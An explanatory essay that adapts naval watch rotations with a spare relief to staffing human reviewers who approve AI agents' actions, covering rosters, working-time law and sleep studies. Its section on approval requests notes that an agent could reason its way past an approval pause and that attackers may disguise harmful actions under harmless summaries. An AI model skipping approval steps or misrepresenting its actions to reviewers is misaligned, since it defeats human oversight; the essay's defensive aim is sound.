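# Naval watch rotations with a spare relief as a model for staffing human review of AI agents

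## Naval watches and the human approval of agent actions

Watchkeeping is how a ship's crew takes turns at duties that cannot stop, such as steering, looking out for other vessels and running the engines. Sailors work for a few hours, then hand over to the next group and eat, sleep or do other jobs until their next turn. This cycle repeats as long as the ship is at sea. Some crews also keep a spare qualified person outside the cycle so that the others don't lose rest when a sailor falls ill.

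Companies that run AI agents are beginning to face a similar staffing problem. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using software to edit files, send messages, spend money or change settings on other machines. Many platforms for building agents can make an agent wait for a person's approval before it takes a risky action. If the agents work through the night, someone has to be awake to answer their requests, and has to keep reading each one before approving it. The worry with any such scheme is that the reviewer will rubber-stamp requests, approving them without examining them closely enough to notice a bad one.

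Nobody appears to have published a trial of a watch rotation with a spare for reviewing agents' actions, though it looks like a ready-made way to staff this work. The case for or against it rests on separate evidence about its parts (staffing, sleep, attention, habit and so on), much of it from work unrelated to AI.

### Posts, watches and sections

A post is a position that somebody must always occupy, such as a helm or a guarded gate. U.S. Navy recruits learn the idea before they go to sea by manning posts in their barracks in continuous rotation. A watch is one continuous period of duty at a post. Sailors also use the word for the type of duty (a "fire watch") and the time of day (the "midwatch" runs from midnight to four), but the period is what matters for a roster. *Watch Standing*, a chapter of a U.S. Navy basic training manual, describes a few types of watch, of which there are probably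 more than a hundred. Most watches last four hours.

A section is a group that stands watch together, and a three-section crew has three such groups taking turns. The watchbill is the written plan of who stands which watch. On an American warship it is part of a larger document, the watch, quarter and station bill, which shows every sailor's place in ordinary cruising, in battle, with a man overboard and in other emergencies. Each sailor has a four-character billet number. The first character stands for the division, the second for the section and the last two for seniority, so number 1203 would belong to the third most senior person in the second section of the first division. During each watch at sea, a petty officer called the boatswain's mate of the watch must make sure that every deck station has a qualified person and that everyone in the previous section has a relief. Reliefs arrive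 at least 15 minutes early to be briefed while the old watch is still at the post.

Sailors name a watch schedule by its hours on and hours off, so three sections standing four-hour watches work 4/8. The 6/12 schedule keeps the three sections but lengthens the watch to six hours. According to a crew-rest edition of the U.S. Navy's *Force Operational Notes Newsletter*, American submarines worked 4/8 until the early 1960s. Nuclear submarines then brought more off-watch duties and longer, more sophisticated turnovers, and the twelve hours off in 6/12 seemed to leave time for both the work and one unbroken sleep. The submarine force has since moved away from 6/12 because its 18-hour cycle fits badly with the body's 24-hour clock.

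With sections A, B and C, and watches that change at midnight, six in the morning, noon and six in the evening, the 6/12 rotation runs as follows:

| Watch | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000–0600 | A | B | C |
| 0600–1200 | B | C | A |
| 1200–1800 | C | A | B |
| 1800–2400 | A | B | C |

Section A stands two watches on the first day and one on each of the next two. Each watch begins 18 hours after the previous one began, so its start time is six hours earlier on the clock. The pattern repeats from the fourth day. Every section stands four watches over the three days, an average of eight hours a day.

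### The spare relief

That table doesn't allow for a sick sailor. If three people share a post, one from each section, and one falls ill, the other two can cover it only by alternating watches, usually six hours on and six off. Sailors call this "port and starboard". *Watch Rotation At Sea*, a surface-ship training slide on the Federation of American Scientists website, calls it "a very taxing rotation". The slide gives 4/8 as the rule for three sections, unless the heat is dangerous or the ship is short of qualified people, as it is when one person is absent from a thinly manned post.

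A spare relief is a qualified person beyond the number the rotation needs. If somebody is absent, the spare stands that person's watches and everyone else keeps their scheduled hours. When nobody is absent, the spare can give in-watch reliefs, which are short breaks in which the spare takes over a post and then hands it back. The spare cannot do both at once. Covering an absence protects the sleep of people who are off watch, while a short break is meant to help the person on watch.

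When three people share a post, the spare is the fourth, hence the name "fourth man". The name appears to be informal, as no official naval document seems to use it for this arrangement, so it can only safely be defined by what the person does. The closest established term is the army's "supernumerary", which the Army Study Guide's *Terms commonly associated with guard duty* defines as an extra member of the guard who replaces another when needed or performs other duties under local orders. That definition covers absences but not breaks.

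Naval sources describe changes of person within a watch, but without a spare. The U.S. Navy wants lookouts to rotate at least hourly, and it has the helmsman alternate with other members of the deck watch as the boatswain's mate directs. The helmsman's substitute is already on duty, so the ship needs nobody extra. For crews on eight-hour watches, the Navy's submarine newsletter suggests a short break in the middle against fatigue and hunger, but warns that additional reliefs add risk and need the same care as any other change of watch. The "fourth man" is therefore best understood as a combination of practices that military documents describe separately, and the combination does not automatically have whatever authority those practices have.

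A fourth qualified person can take a regular turn instead of serving as a spare. *Get the Edge*, the Naval Postgraduate School's guide to crew endurance, recommends a rotation of four sections, either 3/9 or 6/18, when a ship has enough trained people. Everybody then has a regular turn and more time off between turns. If the ship cannot man four sections throughout, the guide suggests concentrating on the control stations, including the officer of the deck and the engineering officer of the watch, so that the people who make decisions are well rested. On a review desk, four reviewers can work as three and a spare, which keeps the hours steady when somebody falls ill, or as four equal turns, which gives everyone more rest on ordinary days but drops to three when somebody is missing.

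### How an approval request works

An approval request is an agent's proposed action, held until a person allows or refuses it. Suppose an agent that maintains a company's customer database concludes that an old table is no longer in use. To delete it, the model produces a "tool call", a structured instruction that names a tool (here the database's delete command) and the details to pass to it (the name of the table). Ordinary software around the model checks the call against a policy, which may let the agent read records freely but require approval to delete a table. If approval is required, the software pauses the agent and shows the proposed call to a reviewer, the person who decides approval requests. The surrounding software has to control the pause, because if the pause depended on the model's own reasoning, the agent could reason its way into skipping it.

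The reviewer sees a summary of the agent's proposed action, the system it would affect, and usually the reason for it. The reviewer allows or refuses the action, the approval system records the decision, and the agent either continues or looks for another way. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, supplies this sequence as a component developers can add to their own agents. The developer sets a policy for the agent's tools, and the reviewer can approve, edit or reject each call that the policy holds back. The option to edit is important because it gives reviewers a reason to read details they could correct, such as a table name.

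Other companies have built similar designs. Amazon's Bedrock Agents distinguishes a plain confirmation from a "return of control", in which the person changes the details of the action or adds information before it runs. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent released in 2025, had three levels of restraint. It asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to supervise it actively on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Active supervision resembles a lookout's duty, while deciding requests one at a time is closer to the work of a sentry at a gate, who has to judge each arrival and will find nearly all of them in order.

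Somebody must also decide which actions to hold for human review. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, in its governance framework for AI agents, names four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and boundaries set by the user. Microsoft has argued to American officials that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should reach a human reviewer. Some developers would go further and relax the requirements as an agent proves reliable. Before anyone draws up a roster, these choices determine how many requests arrive and how many of them should be refused. If the policy holds every trivial action, adding a second reviewer will mostly divide trivial requests between two people.

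The summary is the weak point in the sequence. A reviewer usually sees only a description of the action, and the agent may have written part of that description. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit this by steering an agent into presenting a harmful action under a harmless-looking summary. Sleep offers limited protection, because a rested reviewer may be quicker to suspect that something is missing but still can't see details the screen doesn't show.

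A ship's deck log is a good precedent for recording approval decisions. On an American warship, it is a complete account of events, watch by watch, and can serve as evidence in court. The U.S. Navy forbids erasures. Whoever makes a mistake draws a single line through it, so that the original stays legible, and initials the correction. The officer of the deck signs the log at the end of every watch. An approval log that shows only "approved" and a time falls well short of this standard. To be useful after an accident, it should also record who decided and what was on that person's screen.

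### A review desk and a lone user

A roster makes sense only for a group. Every element of the naval arrangement has a counterpart at a staffed review desk, where several people take turns at a shared queue of requests, mostly from agents that other people have set to work. Reviewing is their duty for the length of the watch. A supervisor can set their hours, send in a relief, compare reviewers' decisions and take an unqualified person off the queue.

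Much of the approval of agent actions happens outside staffed review teams. A programmer starts an agent on a piece of code, turns to other work and clicks on the approval prompts as they appear. This programmer has no watch section and no relief, and stops when the work is done or when patience runs out. Limits on what the agent can touch may help, and so may fewer and better prompts, but a watchbill can't help because there is only one person to schedule.

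The difference also affects how far evidence from one setting applies to the other. In February 2026 Anthropic's researchers reported that experienced users of its agents let more actions through automatically than beginners did, and also interrupted the agent more often. These users had plausibly stopped checking each step and were watching the general direction instead, which they could do because they had set the task and knew what they wanted from it. A reviewer at a desk is more independent, with no deadline that depends on the agent's success, but sees only one request from a stranger's agent and so has much less context.

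An approval queue needs a reviewer around the clock only if the requests cannot wait. A firm that can leave its agents paused until morning, or review reversible actions in batches, needs reviewers only during office hours. The naval model is worth paying for where agents work at all hours and a delay does damage, as it might when an agent is responding to an overnight attack on a computer network.

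A desk with three qualified reviewers on rotation and a fourth in reserve deals directly with absence, and with fatigue if the hours are good, but monotony is harder to address. The U.S. Navy admits that standing by with an extinguisher while others weld "may become boring", and its remedy is to instruct the sailor to remain alert at all times. Reviewers face monotony too. Anthropic and Perplexity, the AI search company, have both warned American officials that people grow used to confirmation prompts and begin to approve without scrutiny. A roster can supply rested reviewers, but it is unclear whether rest prevents rubber-stamping.

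## How many people a rotation with a spare needs

Suppose n people take strict turns at one post around the clock, and each watch lasts L hours. Each person then has (n − 1)L hours off between watches while the others stand theirs, so longer watches give longer rests. The weekly load is 168/n hours per person regardless of L, so reducing it requires more people.

With six-hour watches, the formula gives these schedules:

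| People taking turns | Schedule | Length of cycle | Hours on watch per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6/6 | 12 hours | 84 |
| 3 | 6/12 | 18 hours | 56 |
| 4 | 6/18 | 24 hours | 42 |

Three people are enough for a 6/12 rotation (six hours on watch, twelve off). If a fourth joins, the rotation becomes 6/18, so a "fourth man" preserves 6/12 only if whoever writes the watchbill deliberately keeps one person out of the rotation.

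Rearranging the watches doesn't reduce the average number of hours each person stands per week. Miller, Dyche and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Three Watchstanding Schedules on Submariner Physiology, Performance and Mood*, tried a compressed pattern on nine submariners: six hours on, six off, six on, twelve off, six on, six off, six on, 24 off. Each sailor still stands four watches in 72 hours, the same as on 6/12, and making room for the free day means working 12 hours out of 18 twice in each cycle. Under a submarine watchbill called "Modified 6s", one section stands only the watch from midnight to six, or 42 hours a week, while the other two divide the rest of the day and stand 63 hours each, so the average is still 56.

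The formula counts only time at the post, but sailors also have other work. *Comparison of the Watchstanding, Training, and Maintenance Processes* (Martinovic, 2022), a thesis comparing the U.S. Navy with the merchant marine, cites a government auditor who heard of 100-hour working weeks on two ships based in Japan. It also cites a comparison of two destroyers, in which sailors on the more fully manned ship worked only 0.8 hours a day less.

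The size of a rotation usually depends more on the number of posts than on the spare. A naval bridge in ordinary cruising has three officers and six or seven enlisted sailors on watch, and an officer whom Martinovic interviewed put the total for four rotations at more than 40 people. A typical merchant ship has one mate and one seaman on bridge watch, so three sections need six people. The merchant ship's chief mate stands no regular watch in this account but joins the bridge when the ship docks, and may be the closest thing in either fleet to a spare relief. A company planning a review desk should decide how many reviewers it needs on duty at once before it considers a spare, because each added post requires another person in every section.

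### Cover for absence

For example, if each person is unavailable 5% of the time, or about 18 days a year, and absences are independent, all three members of a three-person rotation are available 0.95³ = 85.7% of the time. At least one person is missing on about 52 days a year. When one person is missing, the other two switch to six hours on and six hours off (6/6), and each person's weekly hours rise from 56 to 84.

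A spare brings the number of qualified people to four, and any three of them can run the 6/12 rotation. The chance that at least three are available is 0.95⁴ + 4 × 0.05 × 0.95³, or 98.6%. Days with fewer than three people available fall from about 52 a year to about five.

Larger desks are more likely to be short-staffed, but their posts can share spares. Three posts on 6/12 need nine people, and all nine are available only 63.0% of the time. One shared spare raises that to 91.4% and a second to 98.5%, so two spares cover nine people about as well as one spare covers three. Sharing works only if each spare is qualified at every post, which is harder to arrange on a ship than at a desk where all the reviewers draw from the same queue.

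Assuming that absences are independent overstates how much a spare helps. Influenza can spread through a whole crew, and a public holiday or a snowstorm can keep several reviewers at home on the same day. When absences have a common cause, the spare is likely to be absent at the same time as the person they would replace.

Four people could instead take equal turns on 6/18. On the same assumptions, all four are available 81.5% of the time, and each then works at a rate of 42 hours a week. One is missing 17.1% of the time, and the other three can then work 6/12. The schedule is worse than 6/12 only 1.4% of the time, the same as with a spare. Equal turns therefore protect against 6/6 as well as a spare does and shorten hours on ordinary days, which fits the Naval Postgraduate School's preference for four sections.

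A spare makes hours steadier, because when four people take equal turns, one illness moves the other three to a new schedule at short notice. They could soften the change by working 8 hours on and 16 off, which keeps a 24-hour cycle at the same 56 hours a week. A spare can also do other work on days when everyone is present. For a single post, though, covering absences is a weak reason on its own to keep the fourth person as a spare.

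### Relief during the watch

When the spare gives breaks, a section has four people for three posts. A six-hour watch contains 18 hours of work at the posts, and each person does 4.5 of them. Calling the four A, B, C and D, the simplest rotation changes one person every 90 minutes:

| Part of the watch | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | Off post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 90 minutes | A | B | C | D |
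| Second | D | B | C | A |
| Third | D | A | C | B |
| Fourth | D | A | B | C |

The average doesn't show that only A and B get a break in the middle of the watch. D starts late and C finishes early, so both work 4.5 hours without a pause. A and B also return to a different post from the one they left. Shorter turns would give everyone a break mid-watch but would require more handovers.

Three sections, each with three posts and one spare, need 12 people instead of nine. Adding a spare to a section with p posts raises the staff by 1/p. This doubles the staff of a section with one post, but adds only 20% to a section with five, where each person gets an hour off in a six-hour watch.

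At a desk with one post and one spare, the same person can give breaks on some of the watches but not around the clock. Suppose the desk tried to save money by having one spare give each of the four daily watches an hour's break in the middle, at 2:30 and 8:30, a.m. and p.m. The spare would work only four hours a day but would never have more than five hours off in a row, and nobody could keep that up.

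When one member of a four-person section is ill, the other three can fill the posts, but no one is left to relieve them for breaks. If each person is again unavailable 5% of the time, all 12 members of the three sections are available only 54% of the time. The rest of the time, at least one section loses its breaks. A manager who has promised both absence cover and regular breaks needs to decide in advance which to drop when someone is absent.

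### The same post on shore

Ships can run on three sections because sailors live where they work and accept longer working weeks than most office workers would. If reviewers work 40 hours a week, covering one post for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people, not counting cover for holidays.

Time off and training raise the number of people needed. A 40-hour week comes to 2,080 hours a year, but after holidays, sickness and training an employee might work about 1,700. A post that somebody must always occupy needs 8,760 hours a year, or about 5.2 people. Four people would cover only 78% of the year, and five would fall 260 hours short. It takes a sixth to create a reserve, of 1,440 hours a year. On a ship with three watchkeepers a fourth person would be a spare, but on shore the fourth is needed to fill the ordinary roster.

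The 1,700 hours already allow for average sickness, but a roster that balances over the year can still leave a particular night short-staffed, so a spare has to be free to come in. In-watch relief takes more people, because a relief seat that is always occupied is another post. Three posts need about 15.5 full-time reviewers, or about 20.6 with a permanent relief seat.

Industry has long used a similar arrangement. Miller and colleagues report that companies operating day and night on eight-hour or twelve-hour shifts use four crews, so that at least one crew always has the day off. Three crews work each day on eight-hour shifts, and two on twelve-hour shifts. Both schedules average 42 hours a week, the same as 6/18, but industrial workers get whole days off, while a sailor on 6/18 stands a watch every day.

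The fourth industrial crew is part of the rotation, so a manager who calls in one of its members to cover for a sick colleague takes away that person's day off. The U.S. Air Force, which also wanted guidance from the study, could not spare a fourth crew for its deployed ground stations and used two or three. Miller and colleagues thought the Navy, too, was unlikely to move away from three teams. A company that can recruit from an ordinary labour market can hire a fourth crew, so if it runs its reviewers on 6/12, it is probably doing so to save wages.

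### Working-time limits

In the European Union, the law may settle the matter anyway. *Directive 2003/88/EC* (2003), the Working Time Directive, sets minimum standards that member states must write into their own law. It excludes seafarers, who have separate rules, but would ordinarily apply to reviewers at a desk. Its main rules limit the average working week to 48 hours, including overtime, and require at least 11 consecutive hours of rest in each 24-hour period and 35 uninterrupted hours of rest each week (24 hours plus the daily 11). The following table compares three strict rotations at a single post with these rules. In the 12/36 schedule, four people take turns at twelve-hour watches.

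| Schedule | Average week, at most 48 hours | Daily rest, at least 11 hours | Weekly rest, at least 35 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6/12, three people | 56: fails | 12: passes | 12: fails |
| 6/18, four people | 42: passes | 18: passes | 18: fails |
| 12/36, four people | 42: passes | 36: passes | 36: passes |

The daily rest on 6/12 exceeds the required minimum by only an hour. A reviewer who stays 30 minutes to hand over and then attends a 45-minute training session uses up that hour.

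The 56-hour week exceeds the 48-hour limit even when hours are averaged. Member states may let employers average hours over four months, or in some cases up to a year, but the average on 6/12 is still 56. Employers can't use the four weeks of paid leave or any sick leave to lower it, because the calculation excludes both. Dividing the 168 hours in a week by 48 gives 3.5, so a post needs at least four people to meet the limit, even before allowing for leave.

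A member state may, however, allow individual workers to agree to more than 48 hours, provided that the employer keeps records and penalises nobody for refusing. It may also relax the rules on daily and weekly rest for security work that needs a permanent presence, or for services that must run continuously. A team guarding a live computer network might qualify. The employer must then normally give equivalent rest at another time, and when one of three reviewers takes that rest, the other two must work 6/6. Three reviewers on 6/12 could be lawful in some countries, but the employer would need each reviewer's consent to the hours and, in practice, a fourth person to cover their rest.

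Night workers' normal hours also may not exceed an average of eight in any 24-hour period, and 6/12 averages exactly eight over a seven-day week. If national law or a collective agreement classes the job as involving heavy mental strain, eight hours becomes an absolute limit for any 24-hour period in which the person works at night. A reviewer on 6/12 who stands the midnight watch and returns at six in the evening would exceed that limit by working 12 hours, as would a reviewer on a 12-hour night shift under 12/36. Each country decides whether approving agents' actions counts as heavy mental strain.

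The directive also gives workers a rest break when the working day is longer than six hours. A six-hour watch is exactly at that limit, so a few minutes of handover would put it over, and an eight-hour shift is clearly over. If the post can't be left empty, a second qualified person has to take it during the break, so the law in effect requires some relief within the watch. Under the directive, employers who organise work to a pattern must also consider how breaks might relieve monotony.

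Merchant ships work under much looser limits. American rules, as Martinovic quotes them, require 10 hours of rest in any 24 and 77 in any seven days, which allows up to 91 hours of work a week. Even 6/6 fits within those limits and leaves seven hours a week for other work. The fact that a roster is legal at sea is therefore poor evidence that it would suit an office.

### The spare on call

A spare's waiting time can't be counted on as rest, because a call can interrupt it. On a merchant ship with a highly automated diesel engine, nobody stands watch in the engine room for much of the day. The engineers take turns on duty, with the alarms connected to the duty engineer's cabin. One engineer told Martinovic that after an alarm in the night he checks his hours and stays off work for as long as the rest rules require. The ship has emergency cover without a constant engine room watch, but it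 loses some of that engineer's work the next day. A review desk that wakes its spare at night should expect a similar loss and allow for it in the next day's roster.

European law is stricter about waiting. According to the European Commission's guidance in the Official Journal of the European Union (2023), every hour is either working time or rest. If the employer requires a person to wait at a workplace away from home, the whole wait is working time, even if the person sleeps. Waiting at home can count as rest if the worker is reasonably free to do other things, but if they have only a few minutes to respond, the whole period is in principle working time. The EU's Court of Justice used similar reasoning when it ruled that a break was working time for a worker at Prague's transport company who had to be ready to return within two minutes.

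Under these rules, a spare who must respond quickly can add many working hours. Suppose four reviewers rotate the spare's role weekly, each working three weeks on 6/12 and then spending one in reserve. If the spare is free all week and nobody calls on them, the average is 42 hours a week, below the European limit. If the spare must be able to reach the screen within minutes at any hour, all 168 hours of that week may count as work, which would raise the average to 84. A spare with several hours' notice adds far fewer working hours and can cover an illness reported the evening before, but can't arrive in time to relieve a reviewer in the middle of a watch.

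Whoever runs the desk will sometimes have to shorten someone's rest. The U.S. submarine force has a rule for this, though only for engineering watchbills. According to a footnote in the Force Operational Notes Newsletter's *Special Crew Rest Edition*, the Engineer, the officer in charge of the department, must expressly permit any watchbill that gives less time off than the length of the watch just stood. Modified 6s needs this permission because one section gets only three hours off after a six-hour watch, while strict 6/6 doesn't because it gives six hours off after six hours on. A review desk could also require a named person to sign for any rest below a set length, but that length should be much higher, and eleven hours would be a sensible starting point.

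## Sleep on a six-on, twelve-off schedule, and why submarines gave it up

Twelve hours off leaves room for a full sleep, even after a meal and some other work. The problem with 6/12 is that a sailor's bedtime moves with the watches, six hours earlier each time. Someone who goes to bed at midnight next goes to bed at six in the evening, then at noon, then at six in the morning, and is back to midnight after three days.

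### The body clock and the 18-hour day

Body temperature, hormone levels and alertness rise and fall in a cycle of about 24 hours, called the circadian rhythm, which makes people sleepy at night even when nothing around them indicates the hour. Daylight, and to a lesser extent meals and routine, correct the rhythm a little every day, which keeps it in step with local time. The rhythm can also follow an artificially short or long day, within limits that Miller and colleagues, drawing on laboratory work from the 1970s and 1980s, put at about 23 and 27 hours. An 18-hour day is far outside that range.

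A body clock that can't follow the schedule runs at its own pace. *Sleeping under the Ocean*, a study of a submarine crew, describes an earlier survey of 20 American submariners on the 18-hour cycle. Their rhythm of melatonin, a hormone the body releases at night, averaged 24.35 hours. At that rate, a sailor's internal night comes 21 minutes later each day and takes about ten weeks to move around the clock, while bedtime shifts by six hours every cycle. So in any three days, some sleeps fall well inside the body's night and others in the middle of its day, and at least one watch comes when the body is set for sleep.

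Days much closer to 24 hours also cause trouble. *Circadian misalignment on submarines and other non-24-h environments*, a 2020 review, describes two researchers who lived 28-hour days in a dark cave in Kentucky. One adapted and the other didn't. In Spitsbergen, 12 people tried days of 21 or 27 hours. Body temperature followed the new day at once in 11 of them, but the rhythm of excretion followed in only three, so different functions of the same body ran on different schedules. Nearly all the staff who worked on Mars time for the Phoenix lander lost sleep, though their days were only 39 minutes longer than usual.

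Nita Shattuck, who studies sailors' sleep at the Naval Postgraduate School, told Connecticut Public (2014) that the 18-hour day was like flying from the East Coast to Europe every day. The comparison is fair, because by the school's rule of thumb the body needs about a day to adjust to each hour of change. A six-hour jump would therefore take about six days, but on 6/12 the next jump comes 18 hours later. Each jump also moves bedtime earlier, and according to the submarine force's Force Operational Notes Newsletter, people adjust better when bedtime moves later, as it does after a flight west.

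The most telling evidence about work that depends on noticing things comes from watchkeeping experiments in 1968 and 1969, which Miller and colleagues summarise. Twelve men stood rotating four-hour watches and looked for faint signals. The share of signals they detected varied by 13% between the high and low points of their body temperature, but false alarms hardly changed. If the men had only become more reluctant to report at the low point, false alarms should have fallen too, so they were probably perceiving less. A reviewer affected the same way at four in the morning would let more bad requests through, and a manager who tracked only how often that reviewer refused good requests would not notice the problem.

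### How submarines came to 6/12

The older 4/8 schedule fits the 24-hour day, and mariners used it for some 700 years, but eight hours off never leaves eight hours for sleep. On early patrols of the Polaris submarines, which carried the U.S. Navy's first submarine-launched ballistic missiles, extra duties and qualification training often filled one of the two daily rest periods, and crews slept only five or six hours a day.

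Two further constraints pushed submarines towards an 18-hour day. Their crews were too small for more than three sections, the Associated Press (2014) reported, and from the 1960s the Navy capped watches at six hours, partly to limit fatigue among sailors running the reactors. Three sections standing one watch each per 24 hours would need eight-hour watches, which the cap ruled out.

A 1969 master's thesis, which Miller and colleagues quote, calculated that sailors had 5.82 hours a day available for sleep on 4/8 and 8.66 on 6/12, with nearly the same amount of work. Nobody had yet measured how much of that time they spent asleep. A later study put actual sleep on the 18-hour cycle at about seven hours a day. Sailors on 6/12 do seem to have slept more, but at less regular times.

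The Navy had already tried a way to get both in 1948, when the physiologist Nathaniel Kleitman tested a "close" schedule aboard the submarine USS Dogfish. It split each sailor's eight hours of watch into turns of two or three hours and packed them into half the day, leaving a long unbroken rest at the same time every day. The crew thought it an improvement, but the Navy never adopted it widely. Miller and colleagues suspect that the short watches counted against it, because people who have reported for duty usually prefer to get it over with.

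### Nine submariners in a laboratory

In 2001, the same researchers compared the 18-hour day (6/12) with two other schedules in a Texas laboratory without daylight. Nine submariners lived for six days on each schedule: first the compressed pattern, which gave them one free day in every three, then 4/8, then 6/12. They all stood the same watches together, and on 4/8 they had the worst ones, from midnight to four and from noon to four. Between and during watches, the researchers recorded their sleep with electrodes, took saliva samples to measure hormones, and tested their reaction time, arithmetic, memory, logic and performance on a simulated periscope.

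Over the last three days on each schedule, the men slept 4.0 hours more on the compressed schedule than on 6/12, or about 80 minutes a day, although both allowed the same time in bed. They reached seven hours a day, which is normal for men of their age, only on the compressed schedule. Their sleep quality was about the same on all three schedules.

The researchers had also predicted that performance would be worse on 6/12, but almost none of the tests showed a difference between schedules. The exception among the reaction-time measures was that the men did about 10% better on 4/8 than on the compressed schedule, which the researchers thought could well be chance. In one memory task the men missed the most items in their first three days on 6/12, but the gap between their worst and best periods was only about 5% of the items.

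This is weak evidence that 6/12 does no harm. The researchers designed the experiment to detect only very large effects because they reasoned that smaller ones would leave a trained submariner within acceptable limits. They put 6/12 last because they expected it to be the most tiring, but the men were still getting better at the tests, so practice probably made 6/12 look better than it was, even after a correction for each schedule's starting level. Six days may also have been too short, since experiments in the 1960s suggested that some losses take more than twelve days to become obvious. Motivated people can rouse themselves for a brief test even when they are badly tired. The men also learned of the September 11 attacks during their 4/8 session, and their pupils were unusually wide afterward. The study supports a claim about sleep, but it doesn't settle whether people on 6/12 make more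 mistakes.

In a later trial at sea, described in *Sleeping under the Ocean*, 40 American submariners slept less on the compressed schedule than on 6/12. The submarine force didn't keep the compressed schedule. In the laboratory, researchers had set everyone's bedtime. On a working submarine, a schedule that requires 12 hours of watch within 18 leaves little spare time when other work comes up.

### The change to eight-hour watches

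The simpler 8/16 schedule replaced 6/12. Each section stands one watch a day, and its watches no longer move round the clock. According to the Force Operational Notes Newsletter, eight-hour watches were authorised in May 2013, and about 60% of the force had since tried a 24-hour watchbill. *Submariners On New 24-Hour Watch Schedule* (Bergman, 2015) reports that the Navy permitted 24-hour schedules in 2012 and that the whole force began changing over in spring 2015, while Navy Times dates the start of the transition to 2014. These dates are consistent with a change that spread from boat to boat before it became general policy.

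Lifting the six-hour cap meant longer duty at the reactor controls. Captain Steven Wechsler, who commanded the Navy's submarine medical laboratory, told the Associated Press that longer and more consistent sleep could offset the fatigue of two extra hours on watch. Commander Seth Burton reached the same view after seven months on the USS Scranton, the first submarine to use the new schedule for a full deployment, according to Medical Xpress' *Navy OKs changes for submariners' sleep schedules* (2014).

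Most of the public evidence for the change is testimony of this kind. Lieutenant Travis Nicks, who had done one deployment on each schedule, told a naval symposium that on six-hour watches the officer of the deck would lean against the periscope with both eyes closed until a junior officer slapped him awake. He said that on eight-hour watches nobody fell asleep while serving as contact manager, the person who tracks nearby vessels. Navy Times also quoted another officer on the panel, who said her engineers no longer had bags under their eyes. The captain of the USS Providence told Bergman that his crew exercised more and performed better.

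These officers had seen both systems, and the account of the sleeping contact manager is more concrete than a general remark about morale. But they were speaking publicly in support of a policy their service had just adopted, and none of them compared two crews on the same mission. Commanders changed other things at the same time. On the Providence, supervisors moved maintenance and training out of sleeping hours and reconsidered which routine reports were worth waking someone for, so the 24-hour cycle can't be credited with all of the improvement.

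The new schedule seems to have corrected the timing of submariners' sleep without lengthening it. Chabal, Markwald and Chinoy (2024), in *Life onboard a submarine*, followed 58 submariners through 30 days at sea on a 24-hour schedule. Wrist monitors, which infer sleep from movement, showed an average of 6.62 hours a day, about the same as sailors get on other Navy ships and no more than the seven hours reported for the old 18-hour cycle. The submariners' body clocks, as estimated from the monitors, moved steadily into line with their watch schedule. They still rated their sleep as poor, and their mood was lower at the end than at the start.

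### The destroyer and the missing section

A study on a surface ship is more relevant to the value of a spare. *Work and Rest Patterns and Psychomotor Vigilance Performance of Crewmembers* (Shattuck and Matsangas, 2014) compared two schedules on the destroyer USS Jason Dunham near the Persian Gulf in December 2012. Of the 52 watchkeepers analysed, 41 worked 3/9 and 11 worked 6/6. Both schedules repeat every 12 hours, so watches fall at the same times each day and the comparison doesn't test the 18-hour cycle. It does show what working 6/6 is like, which is the schedule three people fall back on when one of them is ill and they have no spare.

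| | 3/9 (41 sailors) | 6/6 (11 sailors) |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep per day, including naps on watch | 6.46 hours | 5.89 hours |
| Sleep per day, off watch only | 6.43 hours | 5.66 hours |
| Sailors who napped on watch | 24% | 45% |
| Time on duty per week, all work included | 85 hours | 105 hours |
| Mean reaction time | 323 ms | 372 ms |
| Responses slower than half a second | 7.5% | 11.9% |

The differences in sleep were statistically significant. The differences in average reaction time and in slow responses weren't, but with only 11 people on 6/6, they would have had to be very large to reach significance. The researchers identified naps on watch from the wrist monitors; nobody had recorded one in the activity logs.

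The two groups differed more reliably in their spread. The standard deviation of mean reaction time was 135 milliseconds on 6/6 and 67 on 3/9. Shattuck and Matsangas count 11 of their 13 measures as significantly more variable on 6/6, although the probabilities they print support only nine. They link this result to the moment-to-moment lapses of tired people, but they averaged each sailor's tests first, so the figures measure differences between sailors. Some people on 6/6 reacted about as fast as anyone on the ship, while others were much slower. Reviewers forced onto 6/6 should vary in the same way, and their average catch rate, the share of bad requests they stop, could look acceptable while one reviewer was missing most of them.

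The sailors weren't assigned to schedules at random, and all 11 on 6/6 came from one department, so differences in their work may explain part of the result. The study compared 6/6 with a four-section schedule, so it supports giving a fourth person a regular turn at least as strongly as it supports holding one in reserve.

Shattuck and Matsangas mention an earlier comparison that better isolates the effect of cycle length. On another destroyer, the same sailors worked both 3/9 and 5/15. Each schedule needs four sections and averages six hours of watch a day, but 5/15 repeats every 20 hours. On 3/9, the sailors slept slightly more, though the difference could be due to chance, and their reaction times were more consistent. This modestly supports the 24-hour day, though the shorter watches may explain some of the benefit.

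### Protected sleep

A watchbill sets when sailors are on duty, but it doesn't prevent others from interrupting them when they are off duty. Protected sleep is a period in which nobody may wake a sailor or schedule work for them without a serious reason. Retired Captain John Cordle, who tried a 24-hour watchbill on the cruiser USS San Jacinto, told the Naval Postgraduate School that protected sleep was a separate part of the reform, alongside the watchbill and a change in the ship's daily routine.

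The Force Operational Notes Newsletter presents two versions of the 6/12 schedule. In the first, sailors reliably get seven hours of sleep a day, and their effectiveness is below its best but manageable. In the second, which it calls more typical, paperwork, training, maintenance and "urgent" matters keep cutting into sleep, and effectiveness falls substantially over time. Both versions are predictions from a computer model of fatigue, not measurements of a crew. They suggest that much of the damage people attribute to 6/12 came from the way ships ran it. A company could likewise undermine a well-designed 24-hour roster by scheduling 2 p.m. meetings for people who had worked all night.

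Free time doesn't automatically become sleep, either. Sailors on 3/9 in the destroyer study recorded about 24 hours of personal time a week, ten more than the Navy's planning standard, but still slept less than the standard assumes. Shattuck and Matsangas suggest that people on a confined ship need some of that time for company and privacy. *The Sleep Regularity Index*, a 2025 study of Navy watchbills, also starts from the premise that the time of day affects how suitable an off-watch period is for sleep.

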